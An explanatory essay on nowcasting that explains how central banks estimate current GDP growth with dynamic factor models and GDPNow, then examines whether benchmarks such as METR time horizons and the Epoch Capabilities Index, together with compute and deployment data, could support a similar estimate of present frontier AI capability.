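# Nowcasting AI capabilities: estimating the present level of frontier AI from benchmarks, compute and deployment data

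## What nowcasting is and why it might be applied to AI

Nowcasting, a blend of "now" and "forecasting", means estimating the present value of a quantity when direct measurements are late or missing. Meteorologists used the term first, and a 2008 paper by Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small brought it into economics. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) reports that almost every central bank now has a nowcasting model, and that the usual target is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. Judging how capable artificial intelligence is today is difficult for similar reasons, since the evidence arrives late and in pieces, and much of it comes from a few sources.

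Official GDP figures come out weeks after the quarter they describe, and are then revised. The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, published its first estimate on 29 October. That report, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because BEA had revised investment and consumer spending upwards. Such revisions are ordinary, and for the first quarter of 2026 BEA (2026) published 2.0%, then 1.6%, then 2.1%, and in September 2.5%.

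The wait can be longer than four weeks. Japan takes about six weeks to publish a first figure and Canada about eight. After the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled its first estimate for the third quarter and scheduled the initial figure for 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended.

Statistical agencies and private surveys report on jobs, industrial production, retail sales, trade and housing, mostly every month, and much of this data is published before the GDP figure for the same quarter. Economists long combined these series using simple equations and a good deal of judgement. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues object that a person working this way may rely too heavily on an outdated signal, or on a prompt but unreliable one, and has no systematic way to decide how much a new release should change the estimate. They add that nobody can evaluate an informal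 procedure afterwards. This last problem applies especially to AI, because most statements about its current level are informal judgements.

The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, publishes *GDPNow* (2026), a "running estimate" of GDP growth in the current quarter. The bank adds up statistical estimates for 13 components of GDP and makes no adjustments by hand. It doesn't change the code between the first nowcast of a quarter and the release of the official figure, so every nowcast for that quarter uses the same method.

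The Atlanta Fed (2026) first estimated economic growth for the fourth quarter of 2026 on 29 October, at 3.2%. It raised the estimate to 3.7% on 2 November and lowered it to 2.9% on 25 November. On 1 December, with a month of the quarter left, the estimate was 3.1%. The bank reports which data led to each change. On 18 November, for instance, after new figures on housing starts, it cut its estimate of growth in residential investment from −3.3% to −7.9%, and its estimate for the whole economy fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

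These nowcasts vary in accuracy. The final nowcast for the third quarter of 2026 missed the first official figure by a tenth of a percentage point. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) records worse results for two earlier quarters. For one of them, the fourth quarter of 2025, the estimate was still 5.4% on 26 January.

| Quarter | Final GDPNow estimate | First BEA figure | Later BEA figure |
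|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% (April 2026) |
| Q1 2026 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% (September 2026) |
| Q3 2026 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 4.3% (November 2026) |

In all three quarters, GDPNow's error is larger against the later figure than against the first. GDPNow is designed to estimate the first figure, so that is the fair comparison, but a reader who wants to know how fast the economy was really growing would prefer the later one. Even for GDP, the size of the error depends on which published figure is used.

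### Nowcasts, forecasts, indexes and leaderboards

A forecast estimates a state that does not exist yet. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters predicted annual growth of between 2.1% and 2.4% from 2026 to 2029, which required assumptions about future years. A nowcast estimates a state that already exists, or very nearly does, and that someone with full access could measure today. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because economists also use "nowcast" for estimates of the very recent past and the very near future. The same survey included a prediction of 2.5% growth for the quarter then under way, which is a nowcast made by people instead of a program.

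An index differs from a nowcast in that it scores individual models rather than estimating AI capabilities on a given date. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the index summarizes existing test results, it gives no value for a model that nobody has tested. A leaderboard is a simpler tool that ranks tested models by score, and Epoch AI publishes one based on the ECI.

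If a company finished training a much stronger model yesterday, the index and the leaderboard would not change until someone ran the tests. A nowcast of the best AI in existence would have to allow for that model today, with a suitably wide margin of error, using other evidence such as the pace of earlier models or the computing power the company probably used. An index can be one input to such an estimate but cannot replace it.

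### What there is to observe about AI

The AI systems in question are large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts by training. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Training usually has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used across both stages. Running the finished model also takes computing power, and using more of it for longer reasoning or more attempts often improves the model's performance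 on the same task.

Companies release some of their models to the public and keep others internal, either for a few months or permanently. "The frontier" can therefore mean the best released model, which anyone can test, or the best internal model, whose capabilities outsiders can only infer. Released models are either closed, meaning customers use them through the company's own service, or open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

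There are three kinds of evidence about all these models. The most familiar is scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Current examples are the ECI and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a stated probability.

A benchmark score looks like a property of the model, much as weight is a property of a stone. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out why it is not, with a formula that comes to this in simpler notation:

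$$\text{score} = h(\theta, b, v, p, r, j) + \text{error}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's underlying capability at the time of the test, and it may be several numbers. The function $h$ turns capability into a score. It depends on the benchmark $b$ and its version $v$, how the testers prompt the model or equip it with tools ($p$), how much computing power they let it use on the answer ($r$), and who or what judges the result ($j$). The equation lists everything that can change a score while the model stays the same, but Costa does not estimate it.

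Another group of indicators measures inputs, mainly training compute. Costa compiled a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, taking most of the compute figures from Epoch AI and the data publisher Our World in Data. Compute estimates exist for 43 of the systems, including all 35 open-weight ones but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. None of the closed systems in the sample released in 2026 has an estimate. Estimates are therefore missing for many of the models that a nowcast of the frontier would most need to cover.

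Deployment data come from AI in use, and include the number of users, revenue and the effect on people's work. Field experiments, in which researchers measure how an AI tool affects the quantity or quality of real workers' output, are the most carefully controlled of these, but they are rare. Of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's record, four are field experiments and 62 are benchmark results.

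### The argument for nowcasting AI

Someone who asks how capable frontier AI is now stands roughly where a central banker stands in the middle of a quarter. There are many signals, each partial and noisy, and they arrive at different times. People already combine them in their heads. The proposal is to combine them in a statistical model instead, one that states its uncertainty and changes its estimate by a fixed rule when new data come in. It rests on five premises:

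1. There is a definable quantity to estimate.
2. The available signals share a common component, and a model can extract it.
3. The relation between the signals and the quantity stays known as AI improves.
4. Someone can measure the errors of the estimate afterwards.
5. The estimate comes early enough, and is precise enough, to change a decision.

Costa arrived at a similar list after setting out to forecast when AI would pass certain milestones and finding that the public record could not support the analysis without strong additional assumptions. The resulting audit covers five questions: whether the target is explicit, whether the predictor and the outcome are observable on enough of the same systems, whether anyone has linked successive versions of a benchmark, whether the record includes the testing conditions, and whether the stated uncertainty allows for sources that depend on one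 another. All five also apply to nowcasting, although it is less ambitious than Costa's project because it need not predict when AI will reach a threshold.

GDP is a definable quantity because statisticians chose to summarise an economy in one number and agreed on rules for calculating it. There is no such agreement for AI yet. Costa reviewed 56 further sources, sorted them into 16 approaches to measurement, and found that none of the approaches supplies a single replacement figure. Costa recommends a portfolio of measures, each with a stated role. A single number could still be useful, but somebody would have to define it and defend the definition.

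The case for a common component is strong in economics. Employment, production and sales tend to rise and fall together, and booms and slumps last long enough for the recent past to help estimate the present. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues report that most successful applications of the dynamic factor model, in which a few unobserved factors drive many series, needed only one factor. To show the same for AI, a researcher needs different signals on the same models. In Costa's sample, 26 systems have a METR time horizon, all of them closed, and only seven of these also have a compute estimate. The sample doesn't include every system, so the exact counts would differ in another one, but the pattern would probably hold because it depends on which developers disclose their compute and which models METR tests.

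Bias shared across the series is another, subtler danger, because a factor model counts whatever the series have in common as signal and whatever is peculiar to each as noise. Of Costa's 71 findings, 52 come from a single METR programme, with one collection of tasks and one way of fitting results. If those tasks favour one kind of AI model, all 52 results are biased in the same direction, and a factor model would count that shared bias as capability.

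In economics, part of the link between signal and quantity is accounting. GDPNow can imitate BEA's methods because BEA computes consumer spending partly from the retail sales data that GDPNow also uses. No accounting rule connects a benchmark score to capability, so the link has to be estimated statistically, and it can shift when the test changes. METR has issued two versions of its time horizon measure, and Costa compared seven systems that have results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version had changed every result by the same factor. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so progress looks faster even though the models are the same. Seven systems are few, and the true slope could be close to 1, but joining the two series end to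 end would assume that it is.

Whether an estimate is good enough depends on who needs it. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee does not schedule its meetings around BEA's releases, so even a rough early figure for growth is of some use to the committee. Decisions about AI may depend on something narrower than the general level of capability. Costa notes that tests of dangerous capabilities matter for policy even when their results do not follow the benchmark averages. A precise nowcast of the average would be of limited help to an official worried about one of those capabilities.

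The clearest difference between nowcasting AI and nowcasting GDP is that no official figure for AI is ever published to check the estimate against. BEA's release on 29 October showed that GDPNow had missed by 0.1 points, and its release on 20 February showed a miss of 1.6 points. BEA's figures are themselves estimates and are revised, but the agency produces them by a public method on dates it announces in advance. It also publishes a second measure, gross domestic income, which counts the same output through the incomes people earn from it. For the third quarter of 2026, BEA put growth in that measure at 4.4%, against 4.3% for GDP. Frontier AI has no agency with this task and no equivalent second measure. A modeller can still predict the next benchmark result and check the prediction when the result arrives. That would test how well the nowcast predicts benchmarks, but if the benchmarks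 misstate capability, a nowcast that misstates it in the same way would pass.

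## How central banks estimate current growth

The usual model for nowcasting GDP is the *dynamic factor model*, in which a few latent (unobserved) factors represent the state of the economy and drive the indicators. One equation links the factors to the data, and another describes how the factors change over time.

### The dynamic factor model

The measurement equation is

$$y_t = \Lambda f_t + \varepsilon_t$$

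Here $y_t$ is the list of indicators for month $t$, such as growth in retail sales or the change in the unemployment rate, each rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The factor is $f_t$. Each number in $\Lambda$ is a *loading*, the amount an indicator moves when the factor moves by one unit. If retail sales have a loading of 0.8 and the factor stands at −1, one unit below its average, the model predicts −0.8 for retail sales. If the actual figure is −1.1, the remaining −0.3 belongs to $\varepsilon_t$, the part specific to retail sales that month, which could come from bad weather or a sampling error.

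The transition equation is

$$f_t = A f_{t-1} + u_t$$

With a single factor, $A$ is one number. If $A$ is 0.9, nine tenths of this month's deviation from the average carries over into the next month. The term $u_t$ is each month's new shock. The equation lets the model estimate the factor even for a month with hardly any data, by projecting it from the previous month.

To separate the shared part of an indicator from the peculiar part, the modeller assumes that the peculiar parts are uncorrelated, so any movement the indicators share must come from the factor. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably untrue of large economic datasets, but the method still works if the leftover correlations are small. One factor is often enough, but van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter (2025) at the Dutch central bank chose three in *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth*, mainly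 because the data since 2020 have been harder to summarise.

The loadings and the factor have to be estimated from the same data, but each is needed to estimate the other. In their 2008 paper, Giannone, Reichlin and Small dealt with this in two steps. They first computed the factors as principal components, which are weighted averages of the indicators that capture as much of the shared movement as possible. This requires complete data, so they left out the latest months, for which only some figures exist. They then used the resulting loadings to run the Kalman filter over all the monthly data, including the incomplete months. Finally, they used a regression to estimate GDP from the factors.

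This procedure did not use quarterly series to estimate the factors, or months with missing data to estimate the loadings. Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno removed both limits in 2014 by adapting the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm estimates the factors from provisional loadings, re-estimates the loadings from those factors, and repeats the two steps until the fit hardly improves. Their version can handle any pattern of gaps in the data.

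### Monthly indicators, quarterly GDP and missing figures

To join monthly series to quarterly GDP, the model supposes that GDP also has a monthly growth rate, $x_t$, which no agency publishes. Growth in a quarter is then approximately a weighted sum of five monthly rates. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2021), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, write it as

$$x^{Q}_t = \tfrac{1}{3}x_t + \tfrac{2}{3}x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} + \tfrac{2}{3}x_{t-3} + \tfrac{1}{3}x_{t-4}$$

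where $t$ is the last month of the quarter. The weights come from comparing one three-month average with the one before it. In the second quarter, growth in April raises output in April, May and June, so it counts in full. Growth in June raises output in only one of the three months and counts for a third. Growth in February also counts for a third, because it raises all of the second quarter but two of the three months of the first quarter as well.

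The other complication is the *ragged edge*, the uneven end of a dataset whose series are published with different delays. *DFROG* (van Dijk, van Rooijen and de Winter, 2024) lists the delays for the Netherlands. Consumer confidence comes out eight days before the month ends, unemployment 17 days after it ends, industrial production 39 days after and exports 42 days after. So on 1 September, a Dutch economist has consumer confidence for August, unemployment for July, and industrial production and exports only for June.

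The Kalman filter goes through the months in order. For each month, it predicts the factor from the previous month's estimate, then corrects the prediction with the available figures. If an indicator has no figure yet, the filter skips it when making the correction. The model treats GDP as a monthly series with a figure every third month and gaps in between. The filter can therefore handle both late publication and mixed frequencies as missing data, and the modeller does not need to fill the gaps by hand.

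### How a new figure changes the nowcast

A simplified case with a single indicator shows how the correction works. Suppose the current estimate of growth is 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A new indicator equals true growth plus noise, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1.0. The model expects the indicator to read 2.0, and it reads 3.0. The *news*, meaning the difference between the released figure and the expected one, is 1.0. The weight on that news is the variance of the current estimate divided by the total variance:

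$$\text{weight} = \frac{1.0^2}{1.0^2 + 1.0^2} = 0.5$$

$$\text{new estimate} = 2.0 + 0.5 \times (3.0 - 2.0) = 2.5$$

$$\text{new standard deviation} = \sqrt{(1 - 0.5) \times 1.0^2} \approx 0.71$$

Noisier data gets a smaller weight. If the standard deviation of the noise were 2.0, the weight would be 0.2 and the new estimate 2.2%. With the original noise level, an indicator reading of exactly 2.0 would have left the estimate unchanged but still reduced its standard deviation to 0.71, because a reading that matches the prediction is also evidence.

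If another indicator with independent noise of the same size reads 2.2 a week later, the news is negative because the model's forecast was 2.5. The weight on this news falls to one third because the estimate is already more certain.

| Release | Expected | Released | News | Weight | Effect on nowcast | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 0.50 | +0.5 | 2.5% |
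| Second indicator | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 2.4% |

The second figure lowers the nowcast even though it is higher than the original estimate of 2.0%, because the update depends on how a figure compares with everything already known.

Bańbura and Modugno showed how to do the same accounting in a full model, where several figures may come out at once and refer to different months. The change in the nowcast is always a sum of news times weight:

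$$\text{new nowcast} - \text{old nowcast} = \sum_i b_i \,(\text{released}_i - \text{expected}_i)$$

The weight $b_i$ depends on the indicator's loading, how noisy it is, and how much the month it describes matters for the quarter. An economist can use the sum to explain why an estimate changed. In the spring of 2025, for example, a fall in the stock market and weak output figures for April pushed the Dutch nowcast for the second quarter below zero, and the May figures partly reversed the drop. Van Rooijen and colleagues report that the last estimate, made on 15 July, was 0.08%. The official figure was 0.2%, well inside the model's 68% interval.

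The accounting is exact only if old figures and the model's parameters stay fixed. But agencies revise their data and the bank re-estimates its model, so the Dutch charts include a separate bar for the combined effect of these changes. The effect can be large. In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) report that parameter changes accounted for 6% to 7% of the movement in their nowcast in the years before the pandemic, and 19% in 2021 and 2022.

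### Bridge equations, MIDAS and GDPNow

Central banks estimated current growth with *bridge equations* well before dynamic factor models came into use. A bridge equation is an ordinary regression of quarterly GDP growth on a monthly indicator averaged over the quarter. If a month's figure is missing, a small auxiliary model forecasts it, usually from the indicator's past values.

A *MIDAS* (mixed data sampling) regression keeps the months separate and estimates how much weight to give each one. Estimating every weight freely would require too many coefficients when there are many months, so the usual version makes the weights follow a curve with one or two parameters. The modeller must estimate a separate equation for each pattern of available data and switches equations as new figures come out.

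Neither approach predicts all the indicators jointly, so neither gives an expected value for each release based on the data already published. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues object that a bank using either approach, or most machine-learning methods, can see its nowcast change but can't tell how much of a new figure was a surprise.

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow combines a factor model, which forecasts monthly data that agencies have not yet released, with bridge equations, which turn monthly data into estimates of the components of GDP. In TABE's 2021 webinar *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic*, the bank's presenter described the approach as giving up some internal consistency for accuracy. Its estimates are therefore explained in terms of the components of GDP rather than a single factor.

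Simpler methods do not seem to be much less accurate. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, tested 18 individual models and several combinations of them on China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam. Bridge equations or the dynamic factor model were the most accurate in most of these countries, and bridge equations did well in all six. In India and Türkiye, the lasso and the elastic net, which are linear regressions that automatically drop or shrink weak predictors, did best. Neural networks and other complex methods did worse, probably because GDP series are so short. More than half of all countries have fewer than 100 observations, and the longest series have about 300. However, the test assumed that every indicator for the quarter was available, so its results do not reflect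 the dynamic factor model's ability to handle the ragged edge.

### How accurate the nowcasts are

Van Rooijen and colleagues tested their model on the 41 quarters from the third quarter of 2013 to the third quarter of 2023. They compared it with a random walk (which predicts that growth will equal the last published rate), an autoregression (which predicts growth from its own past), and the average forecast of private-sector economists collected by Consensus Economics. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the typical size of a forecast's error with extra weight on large errors. In the table, a value above 1 means that the other forecast's error was larger than the model's.

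| Rival | Third month of the quarter, all quarters | Last estimate before release, all quarters | Third month, without Q1–Q3 2020 | Last estimate, without Q1–Q3 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.40 |
| Autoregression | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Consensus forecast | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The model is modestly more accurate than the simple rules. In the 26 quarters before the pandemic, the autoregression's error was never more than 11% larger than the model's, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The model's advantage comes from using data on the quarter itself, and before a quarter had begun it often did no better than the simple rules.

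The comparison with the private-sector economists depends almost entirely on the first three quarters of 2020. The economists' errors were about a third smaller than the model's with those quarters included, but about 50% larger without them. Even the second result needs care, because Consensus Economics collects quarterly forecasts only once a quarter, in its third month, so the model's last estimate uses nearly two months more data than the economists had. Two choices by the Dutch researchers probably also make the model look more accurate than it is. They chose its specification by its errors over the same ten years, and they used revised data because past vintages of the indicators were not available.

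Antolin-Diaz and colleagues ran a stricter test on US data. They reconstructed the data available on each day from 2000 to 2019, re-estimated their model whenever new figures came out, and compared the results with BEA's third estimate of GDP growth. The model's root mean squared error was 2.14 percentage points of annualised growth at the start of a quarter, 1.65 by the middle and 1.48 by the end. These are large errors for an economy whose long-run growth rate is a little over 2%.

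A plain dynamic factor model using the same data did much worse, with an error of 1.96 points just before the first GDP release, compared with 2.1 for an autoregression. The better model's advantage over the plain one came mostly from letting indicators respond to a shock at different times, since house sales turn early in a business cycle and employment turns late. It was more accurate than 80% of participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and about as accurate as the survey's median forecast. Federal Reserve staff forecasts were still more accurate late in the quarter.

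Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues traced weekly nowcasts for the euro area, Germany, France, Italy, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom through two crises, in 2008 and 2009 and in the first half of 2020. The models followed the 2008 recession closely, including contractions at double-digit annual rates. By mid-April 2020, when almost no hard data on output or sales existed, they showed contractions of nearly that size because business and consumer surveys had already collapsed. By mid-May the nowcasts for the second quarter ranged from −10% to −60%. This is good evidence that the method detects a severe downturn early, but weaker evidence that it is precise, because the exercise included no rival method and the researchers summarised the errors only in charts.

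### What went wrong in 2020

A standard dynamic factor model is linear, so a surprise ten times as large moves the nowcast ten times as far. It also assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution of constant width. Neither assumption was reasonable in spring 2020, when new US claims for unemployment benefits rose by 332 times their standard deviation from the previous 35 years.

The usual relationships between indicators also broke down. Spending on services normally changes little over a business cycle, but the lockdowns cut it sharply. Unemployment claims and consumer spending normally move in opposite directions, but government income support weakened that link. Loadings describe how indicators move together on average, so they were a poor guide to these months.

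The damage outlasted the recession because the extreme figures stayed in the data. An observation 20 standard deviations from the mean counts as much in a sum of squares as 400 ordinary ones, so a few months can dominate the estimated loadings. When Antolin-Diaz and colleagues fitted a plain model to data that included the lockdown, the estimates were unstable and the procedure often failed to converge. The New York Fed estimated its model on the latest 15 years of data, which would have kept the spring of 2020 in its sample until 2035. It suspended publication in September 2021, citing "the uncertainty around the pandemic and the consequent volatility in the data" in a notice quoted by the Reuters columnist McGeever.

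Some economists deleted the pandemic months from their data or marked them with a special variable. *Nowcasting made easier*, by Linzenich and Meunier, describes a European Central Bank toolbox that can apply either method or trim the outliers, and then compare the results. Other economists changed the model itself.

One change concerns outliers. In the model of Antolin-Diaz and colleagues, the noise in each indicator includes a component with fat tails, meaning that very large values are rare but not practically impossible. For a single indicator with a loading of 1, their formula for the weight on a piece of news reduces to

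$$\text{weight} = \frac{P}{P + R + \delta\,\sigma_o^2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{(\text{news})^2/\sigma_o^2 + \nu}{\nu + 1}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the current estimate, $R$ the variance of the ordinary noise, $\sigma_o$ the scale of the outlier component, and $\nu$ a number that is lower the fatter the tails. As the news gets larger, $\delta$ grows and the weight shrinks. The effect is easy to see with $P = 1$, $R = 0.5$, $\sigma_o^2 = 0.5$ and $\nu = 3$, values chosen to resemble the earlier example:

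| News | Change in nowcast, fixed weight of 0.5 | Change in nowcast, fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.47 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +0.73 |
| 10 | +5.0 | +0.37 |

A surprise of 10 moves the second nowcast less than a surprise of 3 does, because a figure that extreme is more likely to reflect a quirk of one series than the state of the whole economy. This also makes the nowcast slower to respond when an extreme figure is the first sign of a real change.

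Another change lets volatility vary over time. If many indicators produce large surprises together, the model raises its estimate of how much the common factor is fluctuating, so $P$ and the weight on new data both rise. If only one indicator becomes erratic, its own noise term rises and its weight falls. Letting volatility vary also makes the model's uncertainty bands more accurate. About 32% of outcomes should fall outside a 68% band. From 2000 to 2019, 21% fell outside the plain model's bands, which were therefore too wide, and 34% fell outside the improved model's.

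In the third change, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues let the long-run growth rate drift slowly. American growth slowed in the early 2000s, but a model with a fixed average keeps pulling its estimates back towards the old rate, and the plain model's nowcasts were persistently too high after about 2010.

The New York Fed adopted versions of all three changes and added a "COVID" factor that is active only from March to September 2020. It resumed publication on 8 September 2023. Its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page lists an edition dated 7 August 2026, so the new model has stayed in use.

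Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the nowcasts the new model would have produced in 2020. Its nowcast for the second quarter was −2.2% on 3 April and −16.4% two weeks later. In early May, after the April employment figures came out, it fell to −143.1%, an impossible figure because an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. The final nowcast was −36.6%, compared with a first official figure of −32.9%.

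The New York Fed's researchers present this episode on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, as a sign of the model's flexibility. The final estimate was fairly close, but the stated uncertainty was far too small. The 68% band was 2.9 points wide at the start of the quarter and 2.8 points wide at the end, when the estimate was still off by 3.7 points. The model already included a pandemic factor that nobody could have specified in advance.

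In the reconstruction, the new model's final nowcasts before the pandemic had a root mean squared error of about 1.1 percentage points, slightly better than the old model's 1.2. From the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023, their error was about 2.8 points. For the first quarter of 2022, the model estimated growth of 4.1%, while BEA's first estimate was −1.4%. The model changes made it possible to publish a nowcast again but did not restore its earlier accuracy.

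### What the method depends on

The weight on each indicator comes from years of data on both that indicator and GDP. The New York Fed's sample begins in 1985. Even a daily series must cover at least one business cycle before its relationship to the wider economy can be estimated reliably. This was a problem for Antolin-Diaz and colleagues in 2020, when they wanted to use new daily series on card spending, driving and restaurant bookings, some only two months old. They tied each new series to an older one that measures nearly the same thing, such as restaurant bookings to official restaurant sales. A nowcast of AI would have many new series, few old ones to tie them to, and no counterpart to GDP from which to estimate the weights.

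The errors in the indicators have to be largely independent. Suppose the second indicator in the worked example were a near copy of the first, with the same noise, and so also read 3.0. The filter would raise the nowcast from 2.5% to 2.67% and cut the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.58, although the second indicator added no new information. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues therefore advise against adding series that closely resemble those already in the model, and the Dutch researchers found that 24 well-chosen monthly series predicted GDP as well as 129. AI benchmarks with similar tasks or the same testing procedure would create the same false precision.

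The reason a figure is missing also matters. The Kalman filter can safely skip industrial production on 1 September, because the Dutch statistical office publishes it after 39 days whether it is good or bad. If a publisher held back its weak results, the figures that did appear would be too favourable, and skipping the missing ones would bias the estimate upwards. Unlike statistical offices, which commit to a calendar, AI developers decide which test results to publish and when.

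The loadings must also stay roughly constant. Outlier terms and changing volatility help a model handle a temporary shock, but they do not correct a loading that has changed permanently. The modeller needs new data on both the indicator and GDP to do that. The Dutch central bank re-estimates its model on a rolling ten-year window so that outdated relationships eventually drop out of the sample, but with a window that long the model adapts slowly.

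## What quantity would be estimated

A modeller who wants to nowcast frontier AI first has to choose what to estimate because "the capability of frontier AI", unlike GDP, has no agreed definition. The phrase could refer to several quantities, some of which differ by a factor of ten or more on the same day.

### Choosing a target

One choice is whether to estimate the capabilities of the best released model or the best internal one. If a developer's internal model is three months ahead of anything released, and time horizons double every 3.6 months (the pace METR reported in November 2026), the internal model's horizon would be about 1.8 times as long. A 40-hour horizon for the released model would mean about 71 hours for the internal one.

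Data on both targets are incomplete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, and METR cautions against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. After the May 2026 update, it still had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's private data on internal models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

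The published version does include a graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. dprkay (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, that two unnamed models on the graph have the same dates as public ones. Their scores differ from the public models' by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. The gap is small, but two models from one company cannot show what is typical.

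The target can be a rate of growth instead of a level. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the AECI since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A rate depends on more assumptions than a level does. When dprkay redrew the graph with a one-off jump at the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of Anthropic models, the later slope fell to 1.63 times the earlier one, while the latest score stayed the same.

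Estimates of general ability can also differ from estimates of ability in one field. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models have no external tools, but one year of earlier data was too little to rule acceleration out. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

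Test tasks and real work can differ even within one field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because one side of the comparison is an extrapolation and, as Naam discusses, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but a large correction would still leave a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall when Epoch AI's staff tried six models on their own work, with none meeting the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead the ECI.

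The modeller must also specify the reliability, the tools and the budget. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR runs each model inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It also limits the time and the amount of text the model may use. A larger budget can raise the success rate by paying for more attempts. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who paid for one attempt at each task would get about half of them done, while one who paid for several and could recognise a correct result would get about two thirds done.

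### Whether capability has a scale

The modeller also needs a scale, and Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a good one. An *ordinal* scale only ranks things. An *interval* scale has equal steps, so going from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 21. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for temperatures in kelvin. Lewis contends that measures of AI capability are reliable only as ordinal scales, while many popular claims about AI need an interval or ratio scale.

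"Twice as fast" is one of those claims, because it compares the sizes of two gains. If three models released at equal intervals have capabilities $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, the change of pace is

$$\frac{C_3 - C_2}{C_2 - C_1}$$

Moving the zero or changing the unit leaves this ratio alone, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others changes it, even if the order of the models stays the same. Consider three imaginary models, released a year apart, with time horizons of 1, 4 and 32 hours:

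| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 4 | 32 | 9.3 |
| Doublings since model 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 15.5% | 36.2% | 75.6% | 1.9 |

The last row assumes that each model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. All three rows describe the same models, yet progress has become 9.3, 1.5 or 1.9 times as fast, depending on the row.

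Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that depends on such a number, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate is close to two, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That interval cannot account for the choice of scale, which more data would not settle.

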